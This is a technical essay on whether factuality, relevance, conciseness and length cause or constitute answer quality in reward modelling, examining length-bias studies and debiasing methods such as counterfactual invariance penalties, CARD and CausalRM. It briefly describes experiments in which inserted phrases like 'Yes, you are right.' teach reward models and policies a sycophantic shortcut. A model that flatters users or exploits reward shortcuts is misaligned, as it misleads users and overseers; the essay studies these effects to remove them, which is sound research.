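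The dispositional view does change what experiments can show. If merit is a disposition, factuality counts because suitable judges would respond to it, not because a formula includes it, and researchers could discover that by testing such judges. An answer with F = 0.9 and M = 0.9 could also have little merit, if the judges turn out to care about something else. The set {F, M, V} could then pass the test of independent fixability, but only if the model omits something merit depends on. A fair test has to include how the judges would respond to any given answer, along with the text, the query and the state of the world. Together these fix V, so the set fails again.

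What merit includes depends on who counts as a suitable judge. If suitable judges must value facts by definition, then factuality is part of merit by definition. If they are whoever a company hires, merit includes those people's quirks. Still, this view allows perhaps the most charitable reading of "factuality causes quality": greater factuality would cause suitable judges to think better of an answer. This is a testable causal claim in which the effect is a judgement.

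### Made up of indicators or reflected in them

Psychologists have had a similar argument for decades about whether the things they measure produce test results or consist of them. In a reflective model, the construct (what a test is supposed to measure) causes the indicators. For example, extraversion might cause people to say that they enjoy parties. Each indicator is a multiple of the construct plus some error. In a formative model, the construct depends on the indicators instead.

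Bollen and Bauldry (2011), in *Three Cs in Measurement Models*, argue that the word "formative" covers two different relations:

construct = Σ γₖ × xₖ + disturbance

composite = Σ wₖ × xₖ

In the equation for the construct, the indicators x are causes. For example, a stay in hospital may cause people to feel less healthy. The coefficient γ is the size of that effect, and the disturbance stands for everything else that affects how healthy they feel. The equation for the composite has no disturbance, and its coefficients w are only weights. Their example is a researcher who adds up age, sex and race to compare their combined influence with that of education, without supposing that age causes the sum.

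Merit by the standard V = F × M has the form of a composite. It has no disturbance term, and if F and M are above zero, taking logarithms gives an exact sum, log V = log F + log M, with both weights equal to one. It fits Bollen and Bauldry's description less well because they regard composites as a convenience whose ingredients need have nothing in common, whereas factuality and relevance both belong to the idea of a good answer. Kruasom's category of "emergent" variables, in *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models*, seems closer, since these variables are constituted by their components and still mean something as a whole.

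Bollen and Bauldry recommend a thought experiment to find the direction of dependence. If changing the construct should change all of its indicators, the model is reflective. If changing one indicator should change the construct, that indicator is a cause. Factuality passes this test as a cause of merit, but the width of a room would also pass as a cause of its area, which is the same weakness the bare interventionist test has.

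Finding a disturbance would not settle the matter either. Suppose the true standard is F × M × K, where K is courtesy, and a researcher who has forgotten about courtesy compares F × M with careful assessments of merit. The two will differ because F × M leaves out part of the standard, but the differences will look like the effect of an unknown cause. They disappear once the researcher adds K.

Preference learning usually starts from the reflective side, since the Bradley–Terry model treats raters' choices as the product of hidden scores. In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden ask whether such a hidden variable lies behind the observations or whether researchers construct it from them. They conclude that such models are hard to justify unless the variable is real, and that it can cause differences between people. But they deny that this shows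 how it works within any one person. If people at a certain level of intelligence have a 70 per cent chance of answering a question correctly, each might succeed 70 per cent of the time, or 70 per cent of them might always succeed and the rest always fail.

The same is true of the two answers about the sky, where the model gave the scattering answer a 0.82 chance of winning. Each rater might pick it 82 per cent of the time, or 82 per cent of raters might always pick it while the rest always prefer the vague answer. If each rater saw the pair once, the labels would be the same in both cases. But in a divided population, the gap of 1.5 between the hidden scores describes how many raters are on each side, and no rater responds to it.

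Merit can thus be formative with respect to attributes and reflective with respect to labels. Factuality and relevance make it up, and raters' judgements are evidence of it if they respond to those attributes. The judgements are needed because we can't tell from the attributes alone how they combine. Rhemtulla, van Bork and Borsboom (2015) point out in *Calling Models With Causal Indicators "Measurement Models" Implies More Than They Can Deliver* that the same indicators can be combined in infinitely many ways to give infinitely many constructs. For example, complete data on F and M would be equally compatible with F × M and (F + M) / 2.

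Developers who have no agreed standard often choose the weights that best predict some outcome, and Bollen and Bauldry expect a composite's weights to change when the outcome does. Relevance, which raters can see at a glance, might get more weight when the outcome is raters' picks, and factuality might get more when the outcome is whether users' code runs. Both sets of weights could predict their outcomes accurately, but the two totals would be different quantities, and an answer could score higher than its rival on one and lower on the other.

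## Length as a cue, a cause and a part of quality

Length could have a positive weight in one such total, a negative weight in another and none in a third. Srivastava and colleagues list it among the spurious attributes, and under V = F × M, padding an answer doesn't change its quality. But length can bear on an answer's quality, or on how people judge it, in at least four ways, and "spurious" fits some much better than others.

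### Four answers about an egg

Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg to get a firm yolk. "Ten minutes" would do.

Length can sway raters directly. Suppose a model answers a question about cooking eggs with "Ten minutes. Timing matters a great deal with eggs, and experienced cooks give it careful thought." The second sentence is useless to the user, but it may make the answer seem better informed. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked people to estimate the chance that a language model's answer was correct. People saw the answer with either a statement of confidence alone (a median of 9 words), a short explanation as well (24 to 34 words), or a long one (64 to 115 words). Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A randomly chosen right answer got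 a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one about 54 per cent of the time with long explanations and 57 per cent with none (guessing would give 50). The long explanations also offered more reasons, so the experiment doesn't show that length alone made people more confident.

Length can also make room for useful information. A second model answers, "Ten minutes, or longer in the mountains, where water boils at a lower temperature." A two-word limit would have prevented this answer. The limit is a cause because it acts on the writer before the text exists. Once the text exists, its words determine both its length and its information, and the length has no further effect on the information. Scoring rules can encourage length by rewarding added information. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a study of rubric-based training in which criteria met by including something carried 90.2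 per cent of the weight. Responses that met more of these criteria tended to be longer, but meeting more of the criteria for leaving something out was not linked to length.

A third model answers, "The amount of time for which you should boil the egg is ten minutes." This uses 14 words to convey what "ten minutes" conveys in two. The extra words constitute the answer's long-windedness rather than causing it later.

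Finally, length may merely accompany good answers in the data. Suppose writers who check their facts also tend to be polite, adding "Enjoy your breakfast!" to an answer like "Ten minutes." Answers with friendly endings would then be longer and more often right, even if raters ignored the endings.

Preference datasets mix these roles. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) examined 14 commonly used datasets in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* and found that preferred responses were generally longer than rejected ones. Easily impressed raters, useful extra information and polite fact-checkers could each produce this pattern, while a preference for concise answers would weaken it.

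Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, drew a causal diagram in which length is a nuisance feature. They suggest that length correlates with what people want either because the two share a cause or because annotators favour longer sentences. If they share a cause, length only accompanies good answers, and a developer could weaken the correlation by collecting answers from more varied writers. But annotators who favour longer sentences would still prefer them whoever wrote the answers.

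### Why conciseness resists the division

In CROME's global warming example, the oracle lengthens the losing answer to make it more accurate, adding that greenhouse gases trap heat and that darker surfaces absorb more radiation. It shortens the same answer to make it more concise. Both versions count as improvements, so conciseness is a causal attribute here even though length is listed as spurious.

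Ghafari, Kol and colleagues (2025), in *ConCISE*, define an answer as concise if nobody can remove a word from it without harming its meaning and accuracy. To turn this into a score, they have a language model write two summaries of the answer and a pruned version, and they average how the lengths of these compare with the length of the original. A simplified version of the idea is

conciseness = S / L,

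where L is the answer's length in words and S is the fewest words that would convey the same content. "Ten minutes" scores 1, and the long-winded version scores 2/14, or about 0.14.

The content determines S and the length is L, so an editor cannot change this conciseness score without changing the content or the length. The answer about mountains has 14 words, like the long-winded one, but is more concise because it conveys more. If conveying its content takes a minimum of nine words, it scores about 0.64.

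Any standard that rewards conciseness therefore makes length part of quality. Yet length passes CROME's conditional independence test for a spurious attribute. If the causal attributes include conciseness and everything the answer conveys, they determine its length, because L is S divided by conciseness. Once those attributes are fixed, length can't vary, so it adds no information about the reward. The test would give the same result if length were listed as causal and conciseness as spurious.

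When two answers have the same content, the shorter one is the more concise. The *ConCISE* score matched people's judgements of which of two answers was more concise in 90 to 94 per cent of comparisons, while a language model asked to pick the more concise answer matched them in only 39 per cent. But Ghafari and colleagues made their verbose answers by having GPT-4o add filler and repetition without new facts, so picking the shorter answer would presumably have worked about as well as the score.

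Outside such tests, cutting words usually cuts content too. In the paper's paraphrase of the global warming example, the original answer traces greenhouse gases to "fossil fuels, deforestation, agriculture", and the concise version to "human activity". Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the user wanted to know the sources. Ghafari and colleagues make a similar point about legally required disclosures in finance and explanations in teaching, which can look redundant but still matter. *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (2025) classifies about 18 per cent of the content of language models' responses as irrelevant, 21 per cent as additional information and 11.5 per cent as explanation. Unlike the irrelevant content, the explanation is padding only for a reader who wanted just the answer.

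### Desirability and information mass

Hu and colleagues tried to explain the preference for long answers by splitting quality in two. They define the quality of a response as how effectively it addresses an instruction, as evaluated by a particular annotator. Desirability is the probability that the annotator will accept the response. It reflects such things as correctness, toxicity and consistency, and they stipulate that it is independent of length. Information mass is the amount of information in the response. They measure it by conditional entropy, which is roughly how unpredictable the response remains once one knows the instruction. They then assume that

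quality ∝ desirability + information mass.

To test this, they had GPT-4 answer the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval, a set of typical user requests, under a range of prompts. GPT-4 then compared each answer with one it had written without special prompting, so a prompt that made no difference would give a win rate of 50 per cent. Answers won far less often when the prompt asked for them to be biased, inconsistent, illogical or toxic, although their information mass stayed about the same. Changing the amount of information also affected the win rate, which was 16.0 per cent when the prompt asked for concision and 65.8 per cent when it asked for detail. With human judges, the rates were similar, at 10.8 and 61.6 per cent.

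Hu and colleagues define quality by an annotator's evaluation, so their causal findings are about judgements. Asking GPT-4 for detail led it to write answers that GPT-4 and people preferred. Their equation, which adds desirability and information mass, has much less support. Multiplying the two would rank the concise, ordinary and detailed answers in the same order, so the win rates give no reason to prefer a sum.

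Desirability can also account for any result that information mass doesn't explain, because Hu and colleagues vary it through prompts without measuring it. In another test, GPT-4 wrote answers in five length ranges. The win rate rose from 20.7 per cent at an average of 146 words to 71.2 per cent at 708 words, then fell to 67.0 per cent at 913 words, even though information mass was still rising. Hu and colleagues suggest that very long answers become less desirable, perhaps because they are less consistent. That may be true, but if desirability can explain any such gap, the equation is closer to a definition than to an empirical finding.

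The most revealing answers are probably the ones that repeated GPT-4's original response three times. They added length but no information and won less than half the time, so if GPT-4 favored length at all, it penalized repetition more. Hu and colleagues attribute the result to a loss of consistency, but repeating an answer makes it less concise without making it contradict itself. They also say that prompting for verbose answers, full of broad and unrelated details, lowers desirability. Conciseness thus seems to count toward desirability, the term that was supposed to be independent of length.

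Hu and colleagues conclude that length affects win rates mainly by adding information. This causal claim is plausible, but their prompts for more detail made answers longer as well as more informative. A more direct test would compare answers of equal length with different amounts of information, like the two 14-word answers about the egg.

### Lawyers and long memos

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built quality into the texts rather than defining it by anyone's verdict. They had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 carry out 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality (excellent, good and intermediate). The prompt for each level set six features to that level: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, willingness to take positions, and handling of ambiguity. Practising lawyers then made 1,530 comparisons between outputs from different levels.

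The higher-level output was longer in 99.3 per cent of comparisons, and an excellent output was typically about twice as long as an intermediate one. The lawyers picked the higher-level output 66.9 per cent of the time, and the size of the length gap made little difference. When Yang and colleagues divided the comparisons into quarters by that gap, the rate stayed between 64.0 and 70.7 per cent, with no steady rise as the gap grew.

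They then reversed which output was longer and collected 300 new judgements from lawyers who had seen the original pairs. They kept each excellent output and had Claude write a new version of the intermediate one, aiming to make it longer than the excellent output by as many words as the old version had been shorter. If the excellent output had 2,000 words and the intermediate one 1,000, the new intermediate output would have about 3,000. The lawyers' preference for the excellent output fell from 70.3 to 43.7 per cent.

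Yang and colleagues interpret the drop with a simple model:

percentage before = 50 + a + b

percentage after = 50 + a − b

In these equations, b is the part of the advantage associated with length, and a is the rest. The model assumes that being longer helped the excellent output exactly as much as being shorter hurt it, and that nothing else changed. Solving the equations gives b = 13.3 and a = 7.0, so about 66 per cent of the original 20.3-point advantage is associated with length. The confidence interval for the remaining share runs from 5.8 to 56.5 per cent, so the split is very uncertain even if the model is right.

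Yang and colleagues say that this calculation does not separate length bias from substantive quality. Longer outputs may contain more useful analysis, and rewriting an output to reach a word target may change its quality in other ways. If the new 3,000-word memo covers two defences that the old one missed, a lawyer who now prefers it may be judging well, and the label "intermediate" is out of date. If the new memo mostly repeats itself, a lawyer who prefers it has probably been swayed by its length. Either case could produce the fall from 70.3 to 43.7 per cent.

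This is hard to avoid because of how they constructed quality. The prompt affects both the content and the length of an output, and one of its six features, completeness, usually takes more words. The label "excellent" records the instruction Claude received and does not guarantee that the result was excellent. When lawyers graded outputs against a rubric written for each task, the higher-level output scored better in only 54.2 per cent of comparisons, counting ties as half. The rubrics may have missed much of what the prompts changed, but the results show that the ranking depends on the standard used.

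### Experiments with a stated standard

*Penalizing Length* (2025), which concerns automatic scores for translations, defines bias at a given length as

average predicted quality − true quality.

That work takes true quality from human assessments that follow written guidelines. Without a source like this, the predictions alone cannot show whether the difference is positive or negative.

Research on school essays has the same difficulty. In *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?* (Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues, 2020), 84 trainee teachers rated English essays from a set in which short, medium and long essays had the same expert scores. On a scale from 0 to 5, the trainees gave short essays an average of 3.11 and long ones 2.70. The trainees were biased against length if the expert scores are right, but the experts may overrate long essays. Across 2,389 essays, length explained 24 per cent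 of the variation in expert scores beyond what the students' measured proficiency and background explained. If some of that is bias, a long essay is worse than a short one with the same expert score, and the trainees may have been right to mark it down.

Fleckenstein and colleagues side mainly with the experts, because they find it implausible that inexperienced raters would be less biased than highly trained ones. They add that it may be fair to reward length in a timed essay, where a writer needs space to develop an argument, but not in an e-mail.

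*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) starts from the standard that, on school mathematics problems, a reward model should prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one equally often whether the correct answer is concise or verbose. The concise correct answers averaged 171 words, the verbose ones 477 and the incorrect ones 184. An older reward model did no better than chance when the correct answer was concise, but usually preferred the correct answer when it was verbose. Several newer models, which developers had trained on data curated to remove the bias toward verbosity, did worse when the correct answer was verbose.

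By this standard, both patterns are length biases, and the experiment establishes them. Someone who values conciseness could reply that a verbose correct answer deserves a lower score than a concise correct one. That would not justify the newer models' scores when they rate a concise wrong answer above a verbose correct one, unless adding 300 words is a worse fault than getting the sum wrong.

Many tests of length bias pad an answer without changing its content and count any change in score as a fault. This assumes that conciseness is worth nothing, as do training penalties that force scores to ignore length. If the standard for quality includes conciseness, the padded answer should score lower, and the test can show only whether the score drops by the right amount. To know that amount, developers have to decide how much conciseness is worth for that kind of query, or find out from judges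 they have reason to trust.

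## What the distinction changes in invariance-based reward learning

Some training methods require that the reward model's score not depend on length, so nobody has to decide how much length is worth. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) provides the theory behind several of them. It proves that the right way to train such a model depends on whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text. If factuality and relevance make up quality, then quality neither causes the text nor is an effect of it, so it is not obvious which of the paper's results applies.

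### Invariance and its price

Veitch and colleagues started from stress tests. A tester changes a detail that should not matter, such as "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food", and checks whether a program still classifies the review as positive. To make this precise, let Z be the factor that should not matter, and let T(z) be the text we would have seen if Z had been z and everything else had been the same. A score s is counterfactually invariant to Z if

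s(T(z)) = s(T(z′)) for all values z and z′,

leaving aside cases with zero probability.

Nobody can check this directly, because we only see one version of each text. Wang and colleagues, who apply the theory to reward models, note that it is hard to write the 50-word counterpart of a 100-word response. An editor could shorten the response by cutting padding or content, and the definition doesn't specify which.

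Veitch and colleagues therefore divide the text into three parts by its causal relations to Z and to the label, Y. The first is unaffected by Z but may affect Y, the second may be affected by Z but does not affect Y, and the third is affected by Z and affects Y. In one of their examples, Y is the number of readers who vote a product review helpful, and Z is how positive the review is. Enthusiastic reviewers may write in more detail, and readers find detail helpful, so detail belongs to the third part.

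An invariant score can depend only on the part that Z doesn't affect, so it has to ignore the extra detail even though that detail is what helps readers. Veitch and colleagues prove that an invariant predictor can lose information that would have been useful in every setting. In one of their counterexamples, the label equals Z, and the best invariant predictor gives every text the same score. This is an extreme case of a label constituted by the factor that the predictor is supposed to ignore.

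### Two directions and two conditions

Invariance can't be observed directly, so Veitch and colleagues look for statistical patterns that any invariant score must have. These patterns differ between two kinds of data.

Helpfulness votes are in the causal direction, because readers vote after reading the text. Suppose that people who buy books vote reviews helpful more readily than people who buy shoes, and that books also get more positive reviews. Positive reviews will then get more votes even if positivity helps nobody. But in the diagram that Veitch and colleagues use, the part of the text that positivity leaves alone has no other connection with positivity. An invariant score therefore has the same distribution among positive and negative reviews:

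s ⊥ Z.

Star ratings are in the anti-causal direction, because a reviewer who has decided to give a film five stars writes the text to match. Let Z be the film's genre, and suppose that fans of romantic comedies give higher ratings than fans of horror. Reviews of romantic comedies will then contain more praise, so a score that responds only to praise will be higher for them on average. The difference disappears among reviews with the same rating:

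s ⊥ Z | Y.

In the theorem's third case, the text causes the label, but Z and Y are associated only because of data selection. The condition given Y also applies in this case, provided that Z and the part of the text that Z does not affect together contain all the text's information about the label.

Both conditions have names in fairness research. If Z is an applicant's sex, s ⊥ Z is demographic parity, which requires a lender to give men and women the same distribution of scores. The second condition, s ⊥ Z | Y, is equalised odds, which requires the same distribution separately among applicants who repay and among those who default. The two are generally incompatible when repayment rates differ between men and women.

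Developers train a model with a penalty for breaking whichever condition fits the data. Veitch and colleagues use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures how far apart two distributions are. The unconditional penalty compares the distributions of scores for different values of Z, and the conditional penalty does this separately for each value of Y.

Using the wrong penalty measurably harms a model's performance. In one experiment, Veitch and colleagues attached meaningless suffixes to common words and made the suffixes correlate with a review's star rating, so the data were anti-causal. With the conditional penalty, swapping the suffixes changed only 1.4 per cent of predictions. With the unconditional penalty, it changed at least 2.8 per cent, and strong versions of that penalty badly reduced accuracy. In another anti-causal experiment, the unconditional penalty made predictions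 more sensitive to the factor that was not supposed to affect them.

### Where quality belongs

The data are in the causal direction when Y is a rater's verdict on a finished response, and anti-causal when someone chooses the label first and then has a text written to fit it. The legal memos that Claude was asked to write as "excellent" or "intermediate" are anti-causal, and so are the answers that CROME's oracle is asked to make worse.

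Merit, or how good a response is by a given standard, fits neither description. It is closer to the causal direction, since it depends on the text and the text does not depend on it. But the unconditional condition is useful in that direction because a common cause can affect the label without going through the text, as book buyers' readiness to vote does. Nothing can affect merit this way, because anything that changes a response's merit by a fixed standard has to change the text, the query or the facts that the text is about.

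A common cause of length and merit will therefore usually act through the text. For example, careful writers may write more and also leave less out. The part of the text that length doesn't affect is then correlated with length, a case the theorem doesn't cover. Veitch and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work, and say that their procedure would then be "throwing away more information than required". So developers who treat merit as an effect of the text rely on a condition that they have little reason to expect to hold for merit.

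The condition given quality is safer because a perfect scorer always satisfies it. A perfect scorer gives every response a score equal to its merit, so among responses of equal merit the score does not vary and can't be correlated with length, factuality or any other Z, even one that makes up quality. The test can therefore show that a score is imperfect, but it can't show that length is spurious.

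### Complete answers, long and short

Suppose a dataset has 100 long answers and 100 short ones. By the developer's standard, an answer's quality is 1 if it is complete and 0 if it is not.

| | Long | Short |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 80 | 40 |
| Incomplete | 20 | 60 |
| Average score from a perfect scorer | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The perfect scorer violates unconditional independence, because its average score is twice as high for long answers as for short ones. It satisfies independence given quality, because every complete answer scores 1 and every incomplete answer scores 0, whatever its length.

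If a developer enforces the unconditional condition strictly, with scores still limited to 0 and 1, the same share of long and short answers must score 1. If that share is 60 per cent, at least 20 complete long answers get a 0 and at least 20 incomplete short ones get a 1. Any other share between 40 and 80 per cent produces at least 40 errors, and shares outside that range produce more. Accuracy falls from 100 per cent to at most 80 per cent.

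The damage is worse in comparisons, which are what reward models are for. A complete long answer can be paired with an incomplete short one in 80 × 60 = 4,800 ways, and the perfect scorer ranks every pair correctly. With a share of 60 per cent and the fewest possible errors, the penalised scorer ranks 2,400 pairs correctly, ties 2,000 and prefers the incomplete answer in 400.

A gentler penalty might equalise only the average scores of long and short answers, for example by subtracting 0.8 from the score of every long answer and 0.4 from the score of every short one. Complete long answers would then score 0.2 and complete short ones 0.6. No incomplete answer would outrank a complete one, but short answers would score 0.4 higher than equally good long ones, so a penalty meant to remove a length bias would have introduced a bias toward short answers. With β = 4 in the usual training formula,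 the 0.4 difference multiplies the odds of the short answer by exp(1.6), or about 5.

The unconditional condition is better for some data. Suppose 60 answers in each group are complete, and a rater approves all of them but also mistakenly approves 20 of the incomplete long ones. The perfect scorer now averages 0.6 for both lengths, which satisfies the unconditional condition. But among approved answers it averages 0.75 for long ones (60 of 80) and 1 for short ones (60 of 60). A penalty that conditions on the rater's approval would therefore push the scores away from quality.

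Developers thus need to know whether the long answers in their data are better or merely more popular.

### The Causal Reward Model

Wang and colleagues call their method the Causal Reward Model. Their diagram is clearer than CROME's in that it has separate nodes for the true reward and the human label. An arrow directly from the spurious factor to the label represents biased raters. The true reward could be merit, which attributes constitute, while the label remains an ordinary effect.

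To deal with length, they sort responses into 10, 20 or 30 bins by length and train the reward model to minimise

ordinary preference loss + λ × Σ MMD(scores in bin m, scores in bin m′),

where the sum runs over all pairs of bins. A larger λ makes the score distributions more alike. This is the unconditional penalty. They also test a conditional version, which separates the chosen responses from the rejected ones and applies the penalty within each group.

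The conditional version can still penalise a perfect scorer, because chosen answers can be bad and rejected ones good. In the completeness example, suppose each pair contains one long and one short answer drawn at random. The rater picks the complete one, or tosses a coin if both or neither are complete. Among chosen answers, 91 per cent of the long ones and 80 per cent of the short ones are complete. Among rejected answers, the figures are 53 and 23 per cent. The gap between the perfect scorer's averages for long and short answers therefore shrinks from 0.4 to about 0.11 among chosen answers and 0.30 among rejected ones.

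Wang and colleagues' test for sycophancy avoids this problem because the chosen response in its data is always the correct one. They took questions in which the user suggests the correct answer but is unsure of it, and added "Yes, you are right." to the chosen response in 80 per cent of pairs and to the rejected response in the other 20 per cent. After reinforcement learning, they sampled 50 responses to each test question. All 50 contained the phrase for 92.67 per cent of questions with an ordinary reward model, 62.64 per cent with the unconditional penalty and 19.78 per cent with the conditional one.

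The arithmetic of the completeness example may explain the difference between the two penalties. Of the training responses with the phrase, 80 per cent were correct, compared with 20 per cent of those without it. A scorer that responded only to correctness would therefore break the unconditional condition and satisfy the conditional one. Wang and colleagues also added the phrase after the labels were fixed, so it certainly had no influence on them. This makes it a cleaner case than length, which may have swayed the raters or made room for content. (The user in these questions was right, so the phrase was also true. The experiment shows that the penalty can suppress a phrase, which is different from stopping a model from flattering users who are wrong.)

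The conditional penalty did not always give the best results. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues filtered sets of reviews so that every positive one mentioned a certain concept, such as food in restaurant reviews, and trained models to classify reviews as positive or negative. On film reviews, the model with the unconditional penalty was correct about 88 per cent of the time, the ordinary model about 74 per cent and the model with the conditional penalty only about 60 per cent. On shoe reviews, the conditional penalty gave the best accuracy throughout. In tests for discrimination by age, race and gender, the average bias score was 0.121 for the ordinary reward model, 0.084 with the conditional penalty and 0.058 with the unconditional one.

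The length results are harder to interpret. Language models trained with the penalised reward models did better in comparisons with the starting model than those trained with an ordinary reward model and an explicit deduction for length. As λ increased, the reward model also ranked shorter responses higher. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign of reduced bias, but the same trend would appear if the penalty had begun to lower the scores of complete answers because they were long. Telling these explanations apart would require measuring the quality of the responses in each bin.

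In their list of contributions, Wang and colleagues say that the penalty lets a model distinguish true causality from spurious relationships. They explain in a footnote that "true" here "represents the user's belief about what is true". This definition fits a standard better than a cause. Whether length causes raters to approve of an answer does not depend on what the developer believes, but the developer does decide whether length counts towards quality, and the penalty applies that decision. Veitch and colleagues similarly leave it to the analyst to judge which associations are spurious for a given purpose.

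### What stability can show

A common argument for calling attributes causal is that their relation to the reward stays the same across datasets, an assumption built into CROME. Veitch and colleagues also hold causal relations fixed across settings and let other associations vary.

If attributes constitute quality, this stability follows automatically, because a fixed standard gives a response the same quality regardless of who wrote it or who labels it. But any other fixed standard is just as stable. A standard that counted only emoji would give the same text the same score in every dataset, and that would not show that emoji cause quality.

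Stability also cannot show that a list of attributes is the right one for a given standard. Adding length to factuality and relevance leaves the relation to quality perfectly stable, because F, M and L together still determine F × M. The same is true if we keep adding attributes until the list contains the whole text, because the whole text, together with the query and the state of the world, determines quality by any standard.

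An unstable relation between the listed attributes and quality can reveal that the list is too short. Suppose a researcher lists only factuality and looks at responses with F = 0.9. If one generator's responses have an average relevance of 0.9, their average quality is 0.81. If another generator's responses have an average relevance of 0.5, their average quality is 0.45. The relation between factuality and quality differs between the generators because the list leaves out relevance. But the researcher has to measure quality to notice this, which already requires the standard.

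The standard itself can also vary between datasets, for example when a company tells its raters to start rewarding courtesy, and so can how well raters perceive the attributes. Suppose experts notice nine in ten factual errors and novices notice three in ten, while both groups are equally impressed by long answers. Replacing the experts with novices weakens the relation between factuality and labels but doesn't change the relation between length and labels. A method that kept only the most stable predictors of labels would keep length and discard factuality.

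Stability across raters is still good evidence about labels. If length predicts the verdicts in one dataset but not in others with different writers, length probably just accompanied good answers in the first dataset. If adding a worked example raises ratings from nurses, programmers and teachers, the example very likely causes approval, and a reward model that responds to it will probably predict the next group's verdicts too. Developers need these predictions because they can't ask every future user. Agreement can also be indirect evidence about merit when the raters have different prejudices, since people who are misled in different ways are unlikely to agree by accident.

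Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, work out when such agreement is enough. They assume each rater's reward is a weighted sum of some hidden features of the response, plus noise. If one rater responds to features 1 to 4 and another to features 3 to 5, the two raters share features 3 and 4. Given enough variety in the responses and the raters' weights, we can recover the shared features from the data, though possibly in a scrambled form that keeps all their information.

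The shared features are the right ones only if two further conditions hold: every rater responds to everything that should count, and no feature that shouldn't count influences all of them. A single rater who can't spot factual errors would violate the first condition and remove factuality from the shared set. On the second, the authors accept that a spurious factor that sways every rater would look exactly like a genuine one.

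This result holds only under the label reading, on which attributes cause verdicts, because it depends on different people responding to different features. Merit by a fixed standard is the same for everyone.

### CARD

CARD (Causal Reward Disentanglement), the method Ng and colleagues tested, requires the developer to name the spurious factor in advance. An encoder turns each prompt and response into two groups of numbers, and a decoder learns to reconstruct the text from both. Training pushes the first group toward statistical independence from the spurious factor, while the second group can carry information associated with that factor. A small network then computes the reward from the first group alone.

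On artificial data with known hidden features, the recovered group matched the true one well, with an average R² of 0.83 (1 is perfect). The tests on text used a version of the "Yes, you are right." data and a set of shoe reviews in which positive reviews mentioned colour and negative ones mentioned size. Ng and colleagues then varied these correlations in the test data and recorded each model's worst accuracy.

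| Worst accuracy | Agreement phrase | Colour and size |
|---|---|---|
| CARD | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Causal Reward Model | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Ordinary reward model | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Random scores | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The ordinary model's 0.31 is well below chance, which suggests that it learned the shortcut and kept using it when the correlation changed. CARD clearly resisted the shortcut better, though 0.60 is not far above guessing. All the models in this comparison used BERT, a small and old language model, so the differences between their scores are more informative than the scores themselves.

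CARD counts features as free of bias only if they belong to the largest set that is independent of the named factor. In the completeness example, 80 per cent of long answers are complete but only 40 per cent of short ones are, so completeness is not independent of length. If length is the named factor, CARD is designed to group completeness with the spurious features and keep it out of the reward network's input. This builds the unconditional condition into the representation and has the same drawback.

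Taken literally, the definition would also have discarded correctness in the agreement test, because the training data tied the phrase to correct answers. CARD's accuracy of 0.63 suggests that it kept some information about correctness. The method may work here partly because its training enforces independence imperfectly.

With a named factor, CARD doesn't depend on whether attributes cause the reward or constitute it. But it requires that factor to be independent, in the data, of everything that matters for the reward. This independence is plausible for a phrase that someone inserts at random, and much less plausible for length.

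### CausalRM

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang et al., 2026) introduced CausalRM, a more recent method that doesn't require naming the factor. It is unrelated to the similarly named Causal Reward Model. CausalRM splits a language model's internal summary of a response into a "causal" part of 128 numbers and a "non-causal" part of 512. The reward depends only on the causal part. A second predictor is trained to predict the raters' preferences from the non-causal part, while the encoder is trained to make those predictions fail. Other terms in the loss limit how much information each part carries and require the two together to reproduce the original summary.

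The team compared it with an ordinary reward model and with GoalRM, an earlier method that trains the model's representations to distinguish good responses from bad ones.

| Per cent correct | Ordinary | GoalRM | CausalRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer, mathematics | 67.9 | 68.3 | 70.1 |
| Preferred answer, mathematics from other sources | 83.0 | 82.2 | 85.6 |
| Preferred answer, dialogue | 70.6 | 71.1 | 72.3 |
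| Preferred answer, dialogue from other sources | 59.7 | 60.7 | 62.3 |
| Final answers after reinforcement learning, mathematics | 67.8 | 72.5 | 74.0 |
| Final answers after reinforcement learning, other sources | 83.1 | 88.5 | 89.6 |

The gains are modest but consistent on average, and each figure is a mean over three runs. CausalRM was also less sensitive to length. When Yang and colleagues grouped chosen mathematics solutions into bins by length, the standard deviation of the average score across bins was 0.03 for CausalRM, 0.09 for a model with an MMD penalty on length, and 0.12 for ODIN, a method that separates a length score from a quality score. The chosen solutions in these data are the correct ones, so the test compares solutions of equal quality, as measured by correctness. A perfect scorer would therefore give every bin the same average score, which it might not do if the test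 mixed correct and incorrect solutions.

It is less clear why the method works. CausalRM assigns information to the causal part according to how well that information predicts labels, but a spurious attribute also predicts labels in the training data. If raters favour long answers, the preference loss trains the encoder to put length in the causal part, and the second predictor penalises it for leaving length in the other part.

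In one experiment, Yang and colleagues added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80 per cent of chosen responses and 20 per cent of rejected ones before training, so the phrase predicted which response was chosen. They then added it at random to both kinds of response in the test data. CausalRM's accuracy on dialogue fell by only 1.7 points compared with a version trained on clean data, while the ordinary model's fell by 11.4. The limits on information may have reduced CausalRM's reliance on the phrase, since accuracy on the altered data fell much further when the researchers removed both limits. But nothing in the loss specifies that correctness matters to quality and the phrase does not.

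The abstract on the conference page for *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* describes spurious features as "not causally related to human labels". A summary for general readers describes the aim as focusing on "the real reasons an answer should be preferred". These descriptions pick out different features whenever raters are prejudiced. If length sways raters, it is causally related to their labels but is no reason to prefer an answer. The training data contain only the labels, so they support the first description.

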